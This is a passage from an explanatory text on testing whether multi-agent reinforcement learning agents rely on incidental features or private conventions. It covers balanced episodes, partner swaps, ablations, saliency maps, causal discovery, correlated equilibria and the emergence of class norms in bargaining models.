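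Random mistakes make the difference even harder to detect. The table assumes that both robots pick the other bay by mistake in 5 per cent of episodes. The last column shows the approximate number of episodes each robot needs for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant difference between their scores.

| Test | Follows the shutter | Follows the paint | Episodes needed per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
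| Ordinary episodes | 95.0% | 94.1% | 10,000 |
| Balanced episodes | 95.0% | 50.0% | 12 |

The two robots would choose differently in only about 1 per cent of ordinary episodes, so a batch of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such case. Testers can examine these cases separately, as Yang and colleagues do when they calculate error rates by group, but 1,000 ordinary episodes supply only about ten of them. Creating the cases on purpose takes far fewer episodes.

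### Five tests

The natural start is to break the correlation by putting yellow doors on closed bays. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives a formal criterion for passing. If $u$ is the causal feature, $v$ the incidental one and $a$ the action, the policy should satisfy

$$P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u).$$

Once we know whether the shutter is up, knowing the door's colour should not help us predict what the robot will do. A robot that enters closed bays 5 per cent of the time when the door is grey and 60 per cent of the time when it is yellow fails this test.

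If a robot fails after a yellow door is repainted in another colour, its behaviour depends on the colour or on something that changed along with it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call an intervention "fat-hand" if it accidentally alters other relevant things. For example, if the new paint is glossier and confuses the robot's distance sensor, the robot may fail for that reason alone. Repainting the door in glossy yellow would check for this. Tests of this kind miss any feature that nobody thought to vary. They can also miss a convention, because two agents that coordinate by a red and green light will still match each other's actions whichever colour the testers show them both.

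Swapping partners exposes that kind of dependence. The pair with the light can learn any of four conventions (left or right on red, left or right on green), each about equally likely. A partner from another training run therefore has the same convention a quarter of the time, in which case the test misses the dependence. With partners from three separate runs, the chance that all of them share the original convention falls to 1 in 64. A drop in score shows that success depended on who the partner was, but it doesn't identify the signal or habit responsible. The new partner may also be a worse player, so testers should compare the mixed team with both original teams. Swapping cannot reveal a convention that every training run reaches, such as the meaning that level-5 Hanabi agents give to colour hints.

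Testers can remove an input before or after training. If agents trained without the input do as well as those trained with it, as the blind agents in the Prediction Game nearly did, the task doesn't require it, though an agent that has it may still use it. If an already trained agent does worse when an input is removed, this suggests that the agent relies on it, but it could also mean that the network performs poorly on unfamiliar images. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* describes two tests of trained agents in Pong. Agents did worse when the opponent was invisible, although they could still see the ball, and also when the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving while the ball travelled towards the agent. The second result is better evidence that they were tracking the opponent's paddle, because stopping the opponent leaves the picture almost unchanged.

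This test can miss a feature that has a substitute. If the robot can recognise a bay by either yellow paint or a yellow sign, hiding only one of them may not change its behaviour.

A probe test with a single stimulus, like the berry in an empty room, shows whether that stimulus is enough to trigger the behaviour. It rules out most other explanations, since the agent has nothing else to respond to. It misses responses that depend on context, such as avoiding a berry only when another agent is watching. It also doesn't show whether the response matters in ordinary play.

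To check whether a behaviour helps the team, testers can block it and measure how much the score falls. In Hanabi, the convention gap helps them choose which plays to block. A frequency-matched control, which blocks other plays equally often, accounts for the disruption that blocking causes in general. A larger fall than in the control shows that the behaviour helped the team, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't, because another habit may have replaced it.

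### Looking inside the network

A saliency map highlights the regions of an agent's visual input that most affect its output. One way to make it is to blur each small region and measure how much the network's output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 of the papers, that were based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

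Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map highlights the area around it, so it looks as though the agent has learned to aim there. The researchers mirrored the bricks to move the tunnel to the other side, but the highlighting did not follow it, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well.

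This undermines the saliency map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general, though it doesn't settle where the agent sends the ball. The game would never draw a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may have little to do with how it plays. The researchers instead changed the state of the game and let it render the image. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and testing them by experiment.

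In Pong, a map could mislead even when it looked sensible. The map made it seem that an agent that chose the correct action in training understood where to return the ball. When the opponent was hidden, the same agent moved down and missed the ball.

Another method is to train a simple classifier to read a quantity from the network's internal activity, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did with a partner's working speed. Researchers also call this a probe, though it is unrelated to placing an agent in a controlled scene. A successful classifier shows that the information is present, but the agent may not act on it. The classifier's accuracy, like the agent's score, can also fail to distinguish between features that usually occur together. Suppose a network registers only the yellow paint. A classifier trained on ordinary episodes to report which bay is open will be right 99 per cent of the time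 on such episodes, and someone could wrongly conclude that the network has learned to recognise open bays. On balanced episodes, the classifier would be right half the time. To test whether the agent uses the information, researchers would also have to alter that part of the activity and see whether the agent's actions change.

### Learning which variables affect which

Causal discovery tries to infer from data which variables affect which others. *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Causal Discovery and Inference* (Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli, 2025) adds it to three standard MARL algorithms. Each agent first acts at random while the program records its observations, actions and rewards. The PC algorithm, a standard method, then tests which of these variables are statistically independent and draws a graph linking those that are not. During training, the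 agent uses its graph to estimate the average reward for each action. It discards actions whose estimates fall in the bottom quarter, and if any estimates lie above the top quarter's threshold, it considers only those actions.

The researchers ran each combination ten times on three tasks that need increasing cooperation. Agents had to reach their own goals, circle a point as a flock, or pass each other in a narrow corridor. The filter improved independent Q-learning, in which agents learn separately, on the first task, but made no notable difference or worsened results on the other two. It improved VDN and QMIX, which train agents as a team, on the flocking and corridor tasks. The original algorithms were already near the maximum score, so there was little room for gains.

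Briglia and colleagues attribute most of the failures to each agent learning its graph alone, even though the other agents around it are also learning. They could not check whether the graphs were correct, because that would have required a full model of the environment, which would make learning the task by trial and error unnecessary. In *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from the same research programme, Briglia (2026) reports that separate causal models help in partly cooperative tasks but less in strongly cooperative ones. In the roadmap study, this pattern held for independent Q-learning but not for the two team algorithms.

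These results concern efficiency, safety and reward. A detector of unintended associations would have to leave out misleading features, and the roadmap study did not plant one to test whether the graphs would do so.

The red and green light shows why that could be hard. The light has no effect on reward in random play, so a graph learned from that data before training omits it. Now suppose the pair has learned to go left on red and right on green, and a tester makes one agent choose at random to collect new data. The agents then match half the time under either color, and half the time whichever way the random agent goes. Neither the light nor the random agent's action predicts reward alone, although together they determine it. The PC algorithm starts by dropping the link between any two variables that are independent, so it would miss the convention.

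A method that learns only from observation can also repeat the agent's mistake. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* searches for simple formulas that predict a game's internal variables. From one game of Pong, about 8,000 steps long, the search produced a formula in which the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. This is nearly always true, but in the game's actual rule the paddle heads for the ball. That rule is more complicated, so the search selected the simpler formula. Changing the ball's speed by hand and observing the paddle could correct the error. In Freeway, the method produced a formula in which the cars' movement depends on a variable that changes only when the game ends. When the researchers changed that variable, the cars' speed stayed the same.

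### Signals that matter because others respond

Detection works on agents that already exist. To predict an association before training, one needs to know which patterns of behaviour can sustain themselves. For conventions, game theorists have a suitable concept in the correlated equilibrium. Imagine that a signal recommends an action to each agent, and let $\mu(\mathbf{a})$ be the probability that it recommends the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

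$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[r_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - r_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \ge 0.$$

$a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The inequality means that an agent told to take $a_i$ can't gain by doing something else, as long as the others follow their own recommendations. The pair that goes left on red and right on green satisfies the inequality, because following the light earns 1 and departing from it earns 0.

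In the two-seller example, a seller told to charge the high price would gain 2 by switching to the low price if its rival charges high, and 3 if its rival charges low. No signal could therefore persuade a seller that understood its payoffs to charge high in a single round. Those sellers had misjudged the effect of their prices, and better experiments would correct the mistake, whereas an agent that knew everything about the game and its partner would still follow the light.

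In the same calculation, all four conventions for the light satisfy the inequality, so the concept identifies which conventions could persist but not which will emerge.

Economists have studied how such a pattern might emerge. In a sunspot equilibrium, prices or output vary with a random event only because people expect them to, since the event has no effect on anyone's resources or preferences. Woodford (1990), in *Learning to Believe in Sunspots*, showed that people can learn this expectation. In his model, people earn money when young and spend it when old, so how much they work depends on what they expect money to buy later. They correct each estimate by a shrinking fraction of its error. The economy may converge to a sunspot equilibrium even if nobody at first believes that outcomes differ much with the random event.

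A stripped-down version shows what this depends on. Let $d$ be the difference people expect between periods with and without sunspots, and suppose that acting on this expectation produces an actual difference of $b\,d$. After the $t$-th observation, they update by

$$d \leftarrow d + \frac{1}{t}\,(b\,d - d).$$

If $b$ is above 1, the economy amplifies the expectation and a small chance difference grows. Between the 10th and the 1,000th observation, the difference grows about tenfold with $b = 1.5$ and shrinks to about a tenth with $b = 0.5$. The outcome thus depends on how strongly people's responses feed back into what they observe, and in some economic models learning leads away from sunspot equilibria. People must also keep separate estimates for the two kinds of period, because if they ignored sunspots from the start, they would have no expectation to amplify.

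### How a meaningless tag becomes a class marker

*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) showed that a visible tag can divide a population even if it predicts nothing at first. In the model, two agents meet and each demands 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie. If the demands total more than 100 per cent, both get nothing.

| Agent's demand | Opponent demands 70 | Opponent demands 50 | Opponent demands 30 |
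|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Half the agents are dark and half are light, but they are otherwise identical. Each agent remembers the colour and demand of each recent opponent. It assumes that its next opponent will behave like the remembered opponents of the same colour, and makes the demand with the best average payoff. Sometimes it picks a demand at random instead.

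Suppose a light agent remembers 20 dark opponents, of whom 9 happened to demand 70 and the rest 50. Demanding 50 would bring it 27.5 on average, so it demands 30 instead. Dark agents that meet such light agents begin to remember demands of 30. Once a dark agent remembers 15 such demands among 20, with the rest at 50, demanding 70 brings it 52.5 on average, more than the 50 it would get from an equal split. It then demands 70 from light agents, which confirms their expectation of high demands from dark agents.

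The researchers ran the model with 50 agents of each colour. Each agent had a memory of 20 encounters and made random demands 20 per cent of the time. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions and later chance events.

| Periods | Between the groups | Among dark agents | Among light agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Equal split | Equal split | Equal split |
| 150 | Equal split | Equal split | Frequent conflict |
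| 225 | Dark agents get 70, light agents 30 | Equal split | Equal split |
| 260 | Dark agents dominate | Equal split | Frequent conflict |

These runs show what can happen but not how often it happens. In the very long run, equal division is the most likely outcome when memories are long, populations are large relative to memory and random demands are rare. The payoffs suggest that this is because equal division is harder to disrupt. In a population that always splits equally, an agent with 20 memories changes its demand only after about 9 stray demands for 70. Where dark agents dominate, 6 stray demands for 50 from light opponents are enough to make a dark agent demand 50 as well.

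A norm doesn't collapse when one agent changes its behavior. Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure how long the classes last because they so rarely broke down, even in populations of 20 agents with short memories. A forecast that the classes will eventually give way to equality may therefore be correct but useless to anyone who has to deal with the system for a limited time.

*New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* (Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues, 2011) replicates the model in detail and examines small changes to the decision rule. The model's result carries over to reinforcement learning only in part, because the programmers made every agent keep separate records for dark and light opponents. A neural network first has to learn to distinguish the colours, and whether it does depends on how easily it can extract them and whether doing so brings any early reward.

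### What can be forecast

Before training, designers can often tell that some association will form. In the lever game, they can safely predict that a pair of learners will settle on one of the nine best levers, but if they guess which one, they will be wrong eight times in nine. The rules treat these levers alike, so they provide no basis for a better guess. The choice depends on random starting weights and chance early in training.

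The strength of an association is partly predictable. The boat race agents' bias rose roughly in line with the bias in their training community, so a designer could estimate the effect of an untested level from the results at levels on either side. A designer can also use learning equations like those for the pricing programs to estimate how much of the time a pair of agents will stay in a pattern. These estimates are rough and depend on the system. The language model's habit of searching when it saw answer tags appeared somewhere between 70 and 80 per cent agreement in training, and a straight line drawn from results at higher levels would have missed that threshold.

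Predicting which association will form requires some asymmetry. One feature may be much easier to extract, or a language model may respond unevenly to certain histories, as with the letters Q and M. Chance differences between runs can also help with prediction once training starts. In the red and green light example, the agents' combined preference after a few rounds indicates which convention they will probably reach. Designers could therefore inspect early saved versions of the agents and stop a run before a bad convention forms.

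Without another way to predict the outcome, developers have to repeat the training and count how often each outcome appears. An outcome that never appears in ten independent runs could still have a probability of up to 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Bringing that limit below 5 per cent takes about 60 runs in which the outcome never appears, and few developers of large models could afford that many.

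### Comparing the whole with its parts

Designers can also look for trouble in the specification itself. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose comparing what the whole system should do with what each agent's reward and observations ask of it. Let $F^*$ be the intended global specification and $\hat F_i$ the local one for agent $i$. The cases to look for are those in which

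$$\hat F_1 \wedge \hat F_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \hat F_N \ \text{ is true but } \ F^* \ \text{ is false},$$

so that every agent does its own job and the system still fails.

This was tested in two grid worlds, with agents that planned or learned separately and then worked together, as products from different vendors might. In one, two agents had to collect coins in as few steps as possible, and each headed for the nearest coin. When both went for the same coin, the agent farther from it arrived too late, went for the next coin, was late again and kept trailing the other without collecting anything. This happened in 15 of 20 random layouts. In the other world, two agents reached a doorway at the same moment from opposite sides and blocked each other until time ran out.

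In both worlds, the global specification concerned two agents, while each local one described a single agent and its target. The researchers changed what the agents observed or the penalty for each step. For the learning agents that chased coins, a coin counted as farther away if another agent stood in its path. For the planners, the penalty for a step depended on the agent's position in the grid, which broke the tie between two equally distant coins. Each change saved at least four steps on average. In the doorway task, a forced detour let the learning agents through, and both reached their targets in 13 steps, but only 6 of 10 training runs produced a usable agent. The researchers designed each remedy by hand after seeing the failure.

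A careful designer could have noticed the missing co-player before any training. Altmann and colleagues look for gaps between the local and global specifications, but this comparison is less help with incidental features. The yellow door creates no gap, because delivering parcels to the open bay is the right instruction for both the robot and the warehouse. The comparison would reveal a private convention only if the global specification also required the agents to work with partners they had never met.
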